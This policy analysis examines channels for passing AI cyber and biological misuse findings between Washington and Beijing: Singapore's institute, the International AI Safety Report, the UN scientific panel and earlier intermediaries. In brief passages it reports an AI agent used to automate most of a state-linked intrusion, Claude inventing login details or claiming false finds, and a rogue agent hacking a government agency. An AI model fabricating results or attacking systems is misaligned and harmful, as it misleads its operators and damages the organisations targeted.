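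On cyber misuse, the contributors want harder tests of attack skills, better ways to predict how attackers will use AI, faster repair of software flaws, and shared reporting of serious incidents. On biology, they call for uplift studies, agreed limits on acceptable risk, and screening of DNA orders. They also want ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models so that nobody can easily train it back in. They warn that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years.

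That warning is based on published research and on what developers have said about their own models. Nobody at the conference appears to have contributed unpublished results, and the contributors describe the text as a scientific agreement on research priorities, "not a policy document". A government that read it would learn which tests Chinese and American experts think are worth doing, but not how any unreleased model performed.

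The contributors' advice on test reports would still be useful for a relay. They say a report should record the version of the system, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, what counted as success, and the assumptions linking the result to a real risk. This list is close to a standard cover sheet for a misuse finding, and experts from both countries have already put their names to the document containing it. Singapore's institute could turn the list into a form and ask both sides to use it, without itself receiving any secrets.

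### What the institute would have to add

To pass CAISI's pathogen finding through Singapore, IMDA would need one agreement with the Commerce Department and another with a Chinese body that could act on the finding. The Cyberspace Administration would be a plausible choice because it regulates AI services and has held a digital policy dialogue with Singapore's digital ministry since 2024. CnAISDA would be easier to approach but could not commit the government to anything.

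The agreements would have to say who may read the finding, how long Singapore may keep it, and whether Singapore may use it. If a cyber finding showed that certain hospital systems were exposed, Singapore's government would want to protect its own hospitals, and observers could infer what it had learned from a sudden wave of repairs. CAISI would probably accept that risk for a warning it meant to release anyway, but would be much less comfortable with it for a classified result.

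Secure storage requires at least a locked room, computers with no internet connection, and a record of who opened which file. A university can build that, but each government would also need to believe that the other couldn't get in. The institute could avoid much of this problem by not storing the full finding. Two of its scientists could read the transcripts at CAISI and leave with only an agreed set of notes. This would protect the files from theft, although American export law would still apply to what the scientists learned.

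The institute would also need people who could judge the result. Seah and colleagues do not name Singapore among those who ran or analysed the hacking tests, and the institute has published no biological misuse test. It could borrow experts, since Singapore has strong life scientists and a national cyber security agency, but borrowing them from Singapore's defence laboratories would give Beijing another reason for suspicion.

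Repeating a serious test would take far more resources than judging one. Hong and colleagues' biology trial allowed its volunteers a total of nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time, and AISI's ten attempts on its simulated corporate network could have used up to a billion tokens. Reading another team's transcripts and judging whether the testers tried hard enough might need only a few specialists for several weeks. The institute would therefore be limited to vouching for other people's work, which is still one of the more valuable things an intermediary can do.

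Finally, the institute and the finding's owner would need a rule on release. CAISI would never hand over the file without a veto, but a veto could leave the institute holding a serious warning that it had no right to deliver. If the rule made an exception for imminent danger, CAISI and the institute could disagree about what was imminent, and neither government is likely to let a foreign university decide. It would be safer for the owner to approve the exact outgoing text before the institute's scientists see anything confidential. If the scientists found the text misleading, they could refuse to pass it on, and CAISI could change it or take the finding elsewhere.

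### How neutral Singapore can be

Singapore has close security ties to Washington. American warships and military aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement, renewed in 2019, though Singapore is not a treaty ally. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner in goods for more than a decade. Each government therefore has some reason to think Singapore favors the other.

These ties could make its warnings more believable. Singapore would risk commercial trouble by telling Beijing that a Chinese model was dangerous, and trouble with its main security partner by publicly saying the same about an American one. It would gain little by inventing either warning, so listeners have some reason to take both seriously. Reassurances deserve less trust, because telling a powerful partner that its model is safe carries no such risk.

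The licensing requirements in the American chip rule of November 2026 cover Singapore, so Washington can affect what computers the institute buys. An official in Beijing might question the institute's neutrality and wonder whether it would publish an awkward result about an American model while a licence was pending. No public case shows whether it would. The institute could reduce the pressure by testing on computers it already has, but large cyber tests need a lot of computing power.

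The rule may do more damage to Washington's trust in Singapore. American officials worry that chips sold to Southeast Asia will end up in China, and in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Anyone who already sees Singapore as a place where sensitive technology leaks to China will be reluctant to send it a finding meant for China. On the other hand, the rule shows Beijing that Washington doesn't treat Singapore as an insider.

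Under the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, a tester in Singapore halfway through evaluating Fable 5 would have had to stop. A month earlier, Teo (2026) had warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that countries can come to depend on AI systems they do not control, with little insight into how access is decided.

Another order like the June one would bias the institute's results even if every test were fair. Singapore can test China's open models at any time, but it can test the strongest American models only while a company and the US government allow it. Over a few years, most of its independent findings would probably concern Chinese models, and Beijing would notice. The institute could limit this bias by always testing a Chinese and an American open model together, and by saying publicly which closed models it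 had asked to test but couldn't get.

Teo also said in her speech that Singapore would seek out "like-minded countries" to work with on common challenges. Diplomats often use that phrase for the United States and its friends, although she may have meant only other small states. She presented Singapore as a trusted place to develop and use AI and as a host for discussion, but she did not offer to carry confidential warnings between the United States and China. Singapore's government has built its reputation on being useful to both countries, so it might hesitate to take on a job that could anger either.

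### Carrying findings or making them

The best argument for the institute is that people from both countries already come to Singapore. Singapore's officials have twice helped Chinese and American experts agree on a text, and in joint tests its scientists have found problems that a single country would probably have missed. Singapore also needs accurate warnings itself, because it depends on digital systems that other countries build. For an unclassified finding about an open model, the institute could examine the evidence and write an assessment that both sides would at least read.

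The case against using the institute for confidential findings is stronger. It has no public record of holding another state's secrets or testing for biological misuse, and no agreement with either government to pass on findings. Its network includes the American institute but excludes China. The institute could fix these problems in time, but each fix needs the consent of governments that have shown no sign of asking for it. If an early case failed, Singapore could also lose the trust that its conferences depend on.

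A smaller project would show whether the larger one was worth attempting. The institute could run one Chinese and one American open model on the same hacking exercises, and invite a tester from each country to read all the transcripts before it published the results. The institute would need no secret files, and it could avoid most export problems by writing its own tests. Public exercises like InterCode would reveal little about the worst a model could do, so the first results would probably be dull. But the two governments would have to decide whether to send a tester, and they could do so before Singapore had a serious finding to share.

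## Using the International AI Safety Report

A joint test in Singapore would need a new agreement between Washington and Beijing, whereas the International AI Safety Report already has written rules and an adviser nominated by each government. World leaders asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. CAISI could try to get its pathogen finding into the next one.

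### Who decides the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for producing the report. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and content, down to individual words. Each participating country nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and should meet at least twice per edition. When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for consensus. If they can't reach it, the chair decides, and members who still object may add their view in a footnote or appendix.

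The UK government said the principles drew on the practice of bodies such as the UN's climate panel, but they omit the line-by-line approval by governments that the climate reports require. Without that step, it is hard for a government to weaken a finding. China's nominee could object to a CAISI result about a Chinese open model, but the report could still include the result with the objection beneath it. The organisers of the Singapore conference would probably have softened or dropped such a result.

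No government has to endorse the text. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Beijing can therefore let its nominee take part without accepting any particular sentence.

The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and meant to review them before later ones, but no revised version appears to be public. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations read a combined draft. The writers incorporate comments where they think it appropriate.

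The secretariat is the least neutral part of the arrangement. Nine of its 14 members work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The secretariat has no formal power over the content, but it collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term international home. AISI also tests American companies' unreleased models, so an official in Beijing could reasonably see sending findings to the secretariat as sending them to a close US ally.

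### What evidence can enter

The Report reviews existing research, and the 2026 edition uses evidence "published before December 2025". The rules allow high-quality sources without peer review and require the writers to be open about what they used. A company's safety report therefore qualifies, as would a short web post by CAISI, but a confidential test result would not. One clause mentions government confidentiality and security classification, but only as a limit on how open the process has to be, and it gives no one a way to submit secret evidence.

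An unpublished finding could still influence the text indirectly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all reviewed the 2026 draft. A reviewer who knew of an unpublished result could warn the writers that a reassuring sentence would soon look wrong, and the writers could tone it down without saying why. Readers in Beijing would then see a slightly less reassuring sentence with no evidence to support it, and that hardly justifies the risk to the Report's reputation.

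The International AI Safety Report explains that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, especially when it concerns states, and that some testers withhold results because they are too sensitive. Researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban those weapons. The Report therefore can't use the findings that most need an intermediary.

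The Report could cite CAISI's pathogen finding only after CAISI published it, which the reported pause may prevent. If CAISI did publish it, the finding would reach Beijing that day. The Report's only later benefit would be that a Chinese official could cite an international group of scientists instead of an American agency.

### China's nominee and the missing American one

The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, last updated in July 2025, names Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, as China's nominee. The American nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Singapore's was an official at IMDA, the agency that oversees the country's safety institute.

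The 2026 edition lists China among the participating countries, but not the United States. When it came out, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the United States disliked the text or was pulling back from international agreements. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before the report's release.

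The decision had little effect on the evidence. At least eight of the 24 senior advisers work at American universities and institutes, and the writers include researchers from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton. A box on how developers judge biological risk describes the practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On the Chinese side, two senior advisers come from Tsinghua University, and one member of the writing group, Kwan Yee Ng, works at Concordia AI. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft is a Chinese AI developer.

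The UK government expects panel members to share and promote the Report's findings in their own countries. China still has someone with that task, but the United States lost an official who had it and apparently has no one in the role now. If a Chinese result appeared in the next edition, no American official would be responsible for explaining it to the Commerce Department. CAISI has also lost its most obvious way to correct a mistake about its own work before publication. The Report is therefore better placed to pass American findings to Beijing than Chinese findings to Washington.

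Even in that direction, its reach within the Chinese government is uncertain. Zeng is a scientist with no power over a model's release. Three weeks after the new edition came out, two research assistants at a Fudan University centre wrote a commentary on it for Chinese readers, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). That shows interest among academics, but not whether the ministries use the report.

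### An intrusion with no named attacker

In the cyber section, Bengio and colleagues write that "one AI developer" reported in November 2025 that a threat actor had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points.

These details match an account that Anthropic published that month. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It added that Claude had sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were in fact public.

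The Report's version includes how much of the work the model did and how limited the role of people was. It leaves out the company, the model, the number of targets, Claude's mistakes and the accusation against China. The cyber section mentions that groups linked to nation-states use AI for hacking but doesn't name the states. The writers may have wanted to spare the governments on the panel, or they may have wanted to avoid repeating an accusation they couldn't check.

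Leaving out the accusation makes the finding much easier to use in Beijing. A Chinese official can cite the 80–90% figure as evidence of what AI models can do without accepting or denying that China was responsible. But an American official who wanted to press Beijing about its hackers would find nothing in the sentence to cite. Readers can still find the accusation, because the sentence references the original source. This works only because the finding was already public. In a confidential relay, the recipient would have no original to consult.

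### A result that changed on its way to the summary

A short version can also distort a finding by accident. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which teams used AI systems to find flaws in real software. Bengio and colleagues write in their full account that one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had introduced, but their executive summary describes the 77% as a share of "the vulnerabilities present in real software". An official who read only the summary could think that an AI agent can find three quarters of the flaws in ordinary programs, which is a much stronger claim.

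The key points at the start of the cyber section add that the result put the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The full account of the contest doesn't include this ranking, which seems unlikely in a final where the competitors were using AI systems. The key points may have combined two competitions.

This happened in a document that more than 100 experts worked on or reviewed. In a confidential relay, the owner of a finding could insist on approving the final text, but DARPA had no such right here.

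### A biological result with its numbers removed

In the biological section, Bengio and colleagues write that in one study, AI systems without the relevant safeguards provided "substantial assistance" with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. They cite the study with the same reference number they use elsewhere for the tests of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. They don't say how many people took part, how large the uplift was or how uncertain the estimate is.

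According to a separate box, Anthropic's tests found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's thresholds, but Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. A reader who saw only the first passage would probably think the danger was established, and one who saw only the box might think the model had given little help. A reader who also had the group sizes and the margin of error could judge how well the two passages fit together.

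The International AI Safety Report adds some judgement of its own. It notes that earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but that they were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and quickly went out of date as models improved. It also reports that some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials. Readers have more reason to believe these points from scientists who aren't selling a model than from a company describing its own.

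### A Chinese assessment that reached a similar conclusion

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) includes misuse findings on 18 models, eight Chinese, nine American and one French. The testers looked at seven kinds of risk, including cyber attack and biological and chemical misuse, and used three zones to rate the models. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further until its risks are under control.

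None of the 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyber attack, although newer models tended to have worse safety scores in that area. The testers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. They said they would need more detailed work on possible threats before making a stronger claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic similarly reported that year that tests had neither shown their own models to be dangerous nor ruled it out. The agreement is only rough because the thresholds differ, but it is notable that a Chinese laboratory reached this conclusion after testing models from both countries, including two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

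The Report came out seven months later. The text of its cyber and biological sections does not name the Shanghai assessment or any other Chinese laboratory's result, though the opening chapter includes the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 among its examples of general-purpose AI. The two misuse sections also cite, by number alone, about 160 works that the Report had not cited earlier. Chinese researchers may have written some of these, but a reader couldn't tell from the text.

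The Shanghai laboratory published its assessment in English, so language doesn't explain the gap. Someone involved in the Report probably knew about the assessment, because the laboratory based it on a framework it had written with Concordia AI, where one of the Report's writers works. The writers may have preferred what developers had said about their own new models, or doubted the quality of the tests. Whatever the reason, the misuse findings that Beijing received with a laboratory's name attached came from American companies, and the Report gave Washington no visible sign that Chinese testers share its concern about biology.

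One sentence in the next edition would improve this:

In July 2025 a laboratory in Shanghai tested 18 Chinese and Western models. It could not rule out that most of them needed stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, though it said more detailed work was necessary.

This sentence contains nothing secret or dangerous. It would give a Chinese official a Chinese source to cite, and an American official some evidence that the concern isn't just a way to hold back Chinese companies. It would also be an easy way to test whether the Report can carry findings in both directions.

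### How old the evidence is when it arrives

The 2026 edition stopped taking evidence at the start of December 2025 and was published on 3 February. On a yearly cycle, a finding that just meets the closing date appears in the Report about two months later, and one that just misses it appears after about 14 months. If findings are spread evenly through the year, the average delay is about eight months. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, so other models could easily catch up with a similar leap before the Report described it.

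The February edition does not include the results of the largest biology trial. It mentions an uplift study, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported its results. This was apparently the trial by Hong and colleagues, which had ended the previous August. Without those results, the Report said that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could give much more help than the internet alone, and that larger studies were needed to confirm this. The Hong trial was too small to settle the question and used different tasks, so it doesn't refute the earlier work. But a government relying on the Report would know only that some small studies had found little or no effect, and not that the largest trial had also found no clear benefit on its main measure.

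The February edition may now be too reassuring about cyber attacks. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world, and that models still failed at long sequences of steps. In the spring, Mythos completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

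Bengio's team can publish faster through Key Updates, which are shorter than the yearly report. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, Bengio (2025) wrote that important changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks, and that a yearly publication can't keep up. That update, published in October 2025, covered new capabilities, including their effect on biological and cyber risk. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published a month later, covered safeguards and risk management.

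No update to the 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. In September, a Kenyan university was still launching the February text, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI (United Nations, *Panel Members*), which may leave him less time for updates. If a third edition follows the same schedule, its cutoff for new evidence has already passed or will very soon.

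### Shared wording or old news

The case for using the Report is strongest in negotiations. In the direct dialogue, a Chinese delegate would be reluctant to endorse a statement by Anthropic, and an American delegate would hesitate to rely on the Shanghai laboratory. Either could quote the Report on state-linked hackers using AI, or on developers who couldn't rule out that their models would help a novice build a weapon. The Report makes no policy recommendations, so quoting it wouldn't commit either side to a policy. It could also help the delegates avoid arguing about terms, since scientists from both countries have already worked on the definitions.

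The American decision not to back the 2026 edition weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The Report doesn't try to control AI, but an American official might prefer not to have to explain that. An official who did quote it could at least point out that it contains results from American companies.

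The case against using the Report is that a Chinese specialist could have read all of these findings already, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs openly and with more numbers than the Report gives. The Report helps a specialist who has read the originals only where its writers add something, such as a comparison across studies. For example, the Report concludes that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes but played a limited part in the growth of data theft. Neither government could make such a judgement and expect the other to trust it.

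The International AI Safety Report can't do the same for individual tests, because its writers work from published accounts and have no access to transcripts. When they write that a developer "reported" an intrusion, they pass on the claim without vouching for it. Singapore's scientists could do more if they spent a few weeks with the evidence.

The Report can't be used to pass on misuse findings that are still private, because its rules exclude them. For public findings, its main benefit is political, because officials who distrust each other's laboratories can both quote it. That is worth having, particularly if the next edition includes Chinese results. But the Report would do little for the owner of a finding who has an urgent warning or a result that needs checking.

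If CAISI publishes its pathogen finding, it should assume that the Report's writers will reduce it to one or two sentences. It could begin its own account with a summary of that length that includes the model's name, the group sizes and the margin of error. The writers could still change the wording, but they would be less likely to leave out the numbers by accident.

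## Using the UN scientific panel on AI

The International AI Safety Report lost its American nominee when Washington declined to back the 2026 edition. The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals and don't represent their governments, so the panel can't lose its American members because Washington declines to back it.

### Forty members and a limited mandate

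The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel synthesises and analyses "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it, and can add shorter thematic briefs. It could therefore tell governments that a model helps novices with a pathogen, but not that they should restrict the model.

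The United Nations' *FAQ* describes an open call in autumn 2025 that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General picked 40 people for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, giving some weight to governments' nominations. The General Assembly then appointed them until February 2029. No more than two members share a nationality. Members must disclose interests that could bias them, and they promise not to take instructions from any government.

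The United States and China each have two members on the panel, the maximum allowed. The Americans are the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs the research institute ZJ Lab, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Song's institute is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. None of the four is known mainly for testing models for misuse.

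### How Washington and Beijing voted

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, although the United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

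Six months later, in February 2026, Washington took a harder line. It requested a recorded vote in the General Assembly on appointing the panel's members and objected strongly to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote, according to the United Nations.

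Neither government has changed course since. Trump still opposes global rules on AI, though the panel does not make rules. Xi has presented China as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

### A report written in six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half, using figures that ran through May. The newest evidence was therefore about a month old at publication, compared with two months for the International AI Safety Report. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

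The panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreement, and it does this where studies conflict. For example, the preliminary report describes a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. But the report doesn't record disagreement among the panel's members. Members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel can add a footnote when they object, whereas the UN text contains no dissenting notes. As a result, readers in Washington and Beijing can't tell whether the other country's members resisted a sentence.

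### What the panel wrote about misuse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) devotes a long box to cyber capabilities, focusing on Anthropic's Mythos. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed data packets. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real programs, the newest models succeeded in 83.1% of cases, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

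The box also reports that security fixes to the Firefox browser rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but by its own figures the increase is at least 1,300%. The error doesn't weaken the warning, but the owner of a relayed finding would want the chance to correct it.

The examples come largely from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which used Mythos to check Firefox. This is an awkward basis for the panel's main cyber findings, because the panel warns elsewhere that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute had by then published its own test of Mythos, but the box leaves out both the test and its limits, which would have helped officials judge how far to trust the examples.

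The panel cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored intrusion, in a numbered reference, to support a sentence about how people could misuse open models. The account is weak support for that sentence because Claude is a closed model. The panel also leaves out how much of the intrusion Claude carried out, which the International AI Safety Report includes.

Biology gets much less space. The panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It lists the subject among the gaps in the evidence, which is fair given how inconclusive Hong and colleagues' trial was. But that passage cites no study, and the report describes no uplift experiments. A government that read it would learn that scientists are unsure, but not how many people they had tested.

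Ressa said the text is so cautious because 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern. Such a text is useful to an official who wants a claim that nobody can dismiss as alarmist, but a new and disputed test result would be the hardest to include.

Others left out more detail when they summarised the report. Fudan's long commentary, published five days later, lists cyberattacks as a risk from AI agents and biological misuse as an evidence gap. It doesn't mention Mythos or any of the flaws, though it points out that the panel recognised the Chinese open models Qwen and DeepSeek.

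### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its report on 6–7 July at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a forum that the same resolution had created. All 193 UN members could take part, along with companies, scientists and civil society groups. The dialogue can't regulate or enforce anything. Misuse fell mainly under one of its four themes, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The others covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights.

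Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States. Brookings summarises her remarks as arguing for adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, which is roughly what the panel had tried to provide.

Brookings describes no statement by the Chinese government at the dialogue. But at a related UN summit in Geneva that week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools and expertise for evaluating models. The academy tests models itself, so its offer could lead to more contact between testers than a speech would. Neither government appears to have responded publicly to what the panel wrote about biological or cyber misuse.

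Several experts who discussed the meeting with Brookings later that month thought it had gone fairly well, partly because the panel had moved the discussion beyond helping countries build capacity and into safety. Others found it abstract and saw no clear next step. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that.

### Whether it could carry an unpublished finding

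If CAISI wanted to give its pathogen finding to the panel without publishing it, a CAISI scientist could describe the result to a few members. The phrase "existing research" doesn't strictly require publication, and the panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The members might then put a general sentence in the report, like the uncited line on biology, but readers couldn't check it.

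CAISI would also want to approve the exact wording. The members' promise not to accept instructions from governments makes that difficult, since a government's veto over a sentence looks very much like an instruction. A member could still ask CAISI to check facts, as journalists do with their sources, without breaking the promise. CAISI could then point out errors but couldn't stop publication.

Secure handling is another problem, because the panel's public documents describe no arrangements for secret material. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and the 21 people in its secretariat include staff from the UN's telecommunications, education and human rights bodies. A 1946 convention makes the papers of UN experts on mission inviolable, so a government that respects it can't seize the members' papers, but the convention doesn't protect them from hacking. The panel has members from Russia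 and Iran as well as China, which adds to the doubts about whether export law allows showing it a controlled test method.

A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution said that the resolution itself did "not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By July, the text also limited the activities of the panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain, and that wording survived. Members who want to keep a subject off the agenda can therefore cite the limit against the panel's own work.

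The military exclusion doesn't bar all cyber results, since the panel included the Mythos examples. It depends on the threat the testers imagined. CAISI assumed a lone novice in its pathogen test, so the results fall within the mandate. If CAISI had assumed a state weapons programme, the same transcripts would fall outside it, because the panel says it has no mandate for chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Cyber findings are harder to sort, because criminals and military hackers exploit the same flaws in the same hospitals. A warning about criminals should be acceptable, but one about hackers working for an army would be easy to challenge.

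No government can formally stop the panel from publishing a sentence. The UN says the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, and the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. Bengio said people who had watched governments argue over summaries of the UN's climate reports had advised the panel to keep the science separate from policy discussion. Governments can still apply pressure. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the panel updates the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year to hear views. The co-chairs met member states in New York on 19 June, less than two weeks before the report came out.

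How the panel defines "consensus" could decide whether a contested finding appears in its report. Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on", but the report's disclaimer describes a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point. If each of the 40 members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a sentence, the chance that all 40 would accept it would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If the panel could overrule up to four objectors, the sentence would have about a 95% chance of being accepted. Real members influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a rule close to unanimity would give the two Chinese members or the two Americans nearly a veto. The panel didn't state in the report which rule it used.

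### Universal membership and American distrust

China has good reasons to prefer the panel to the other candidates. It voted for the panel and has as many members on it as the United States, whereas it is outside the network of safety institutes. Beijing could quote the panel's report without appearing to accept an American judgement. The panel's funding is less balanced, since the donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation. Fudan's commentary notes this reliance on rich countries but treats it as a fair way for them to contribute.

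The US government has nearly the opposite view of the UN. American officials object to the panel itself, even if its refusal to make recommendations makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing", as Ressa argued. After the February vote, a CAISI official who gave the panel an unpublished result would be helping an institution that the United States had tried to stop.

A relay through the panel would therefore fail in both directions, for different reasons. Beijing would probably take an American finding seriously, but Washington would never pass it to the panel. A Chinese finding would be more likely to reach the panel, because Beijing supports the panel, but American officials would have a political reason to ignore what the panel passed on. The panel's two American members could explain a Chinese finding to colleagues at home, but neither has any authority over policy.

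The panel also sends its reports to every government at once. This suits a warning about an open model, because hospitals in Kenya and Brazil need it as much as those in the United States and China. It also makes sharing somewhat easier for an American official to defend, since the information wouldn't go only to Beijing. But a finding that is safe to share with one government may not be safe to share with 193, so CAISI could publish almost anything the panel could pass on itself.

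A thematic brief would be a better use of the panel. It could put published American and Chinese misuse tests side by side and explain why they differ, which the International AI Safety Report has not done. The panel has so far suggested briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and governance, but it can choose others. The two American members could propose a brief on misuse tests without asking their government.

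### China's own organisation

China is also building the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish it by the Shanghai AI conference of July 2026. The experts Brookings consulted noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said the launch was more about optics than clear commitments.

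If CAISI sent a finding to an organisation in Shanghai, it would in effect be sending it to China. American export law would treat the transfer that way, Chinese security law would apply to the staff who received it, and CAISI could not plausibly deny having told Beijing. CAISI would do better to use the direct channel, where it would at least know who was receiving the finding.

Kydd's argument for biased mediators offers a partial defence, since Beijing would readily believe a warning about a Chinese model from an organisation it founded. But the organisation would have to be willing to issue it.

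Like the Shanghai organisation, the UN has its headquarters in one of the two countries. But a treaty protects its premises and archives in New York from American officials, and China has a vote in the General Assembly, while the United States has no vote in the Shanghai organisation.

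## What four earlier intermediaries passed on and what was lost

The public record contains no case of anyone relaying a confidential AI misuse finding between Washington and Beijing, so evidence on how intermediaries perform has to come from other fields. In Geneva, seismologists persuaded Cold War rivals to exchange data that could expose a secret nuclear test. NASA collects pilots' reports of their own errors and passes the lessons to the regulator that could punish them. The UN's climate panel lets governments approve the summaries that its scientists write. In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) studied the origins of COVID-19 jointly with China, which held most of the evidence.

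### Seismic data in Geneva

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and seismometers in other countries can detect it. A treaty banning all nuclear tests would therefore depend on seismic records. Each government held the records from its own stations, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how to pool them. Sweden, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance, later supplied the group's chairman, Ola Dahlman, and one of its data centres.

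The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as when it arrived and how strong it was. Level II was the waveform, the full trace of the ground's movement. Each government sent its data through its own national centre, so the international side received only what governments had agreed to supply.

The first trial ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984 (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts*). Reports from 37 countries travelled over the World Meteorological Organization's circuits (Romney, Huszar and colleagues, *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*). National weather services already used those circuits, so the experts didn't have to persuade rival governments to accept a new network.

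The second trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, and the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published the experts' first account of it two months later. For 42 days, 34 countries sent data from 60 stations to four international centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The centres compared their lists of events daily and issued joint bulletins. The Soviet Union and the United States therefore each supplied data, processed everyone else's and saw the other's analysis.

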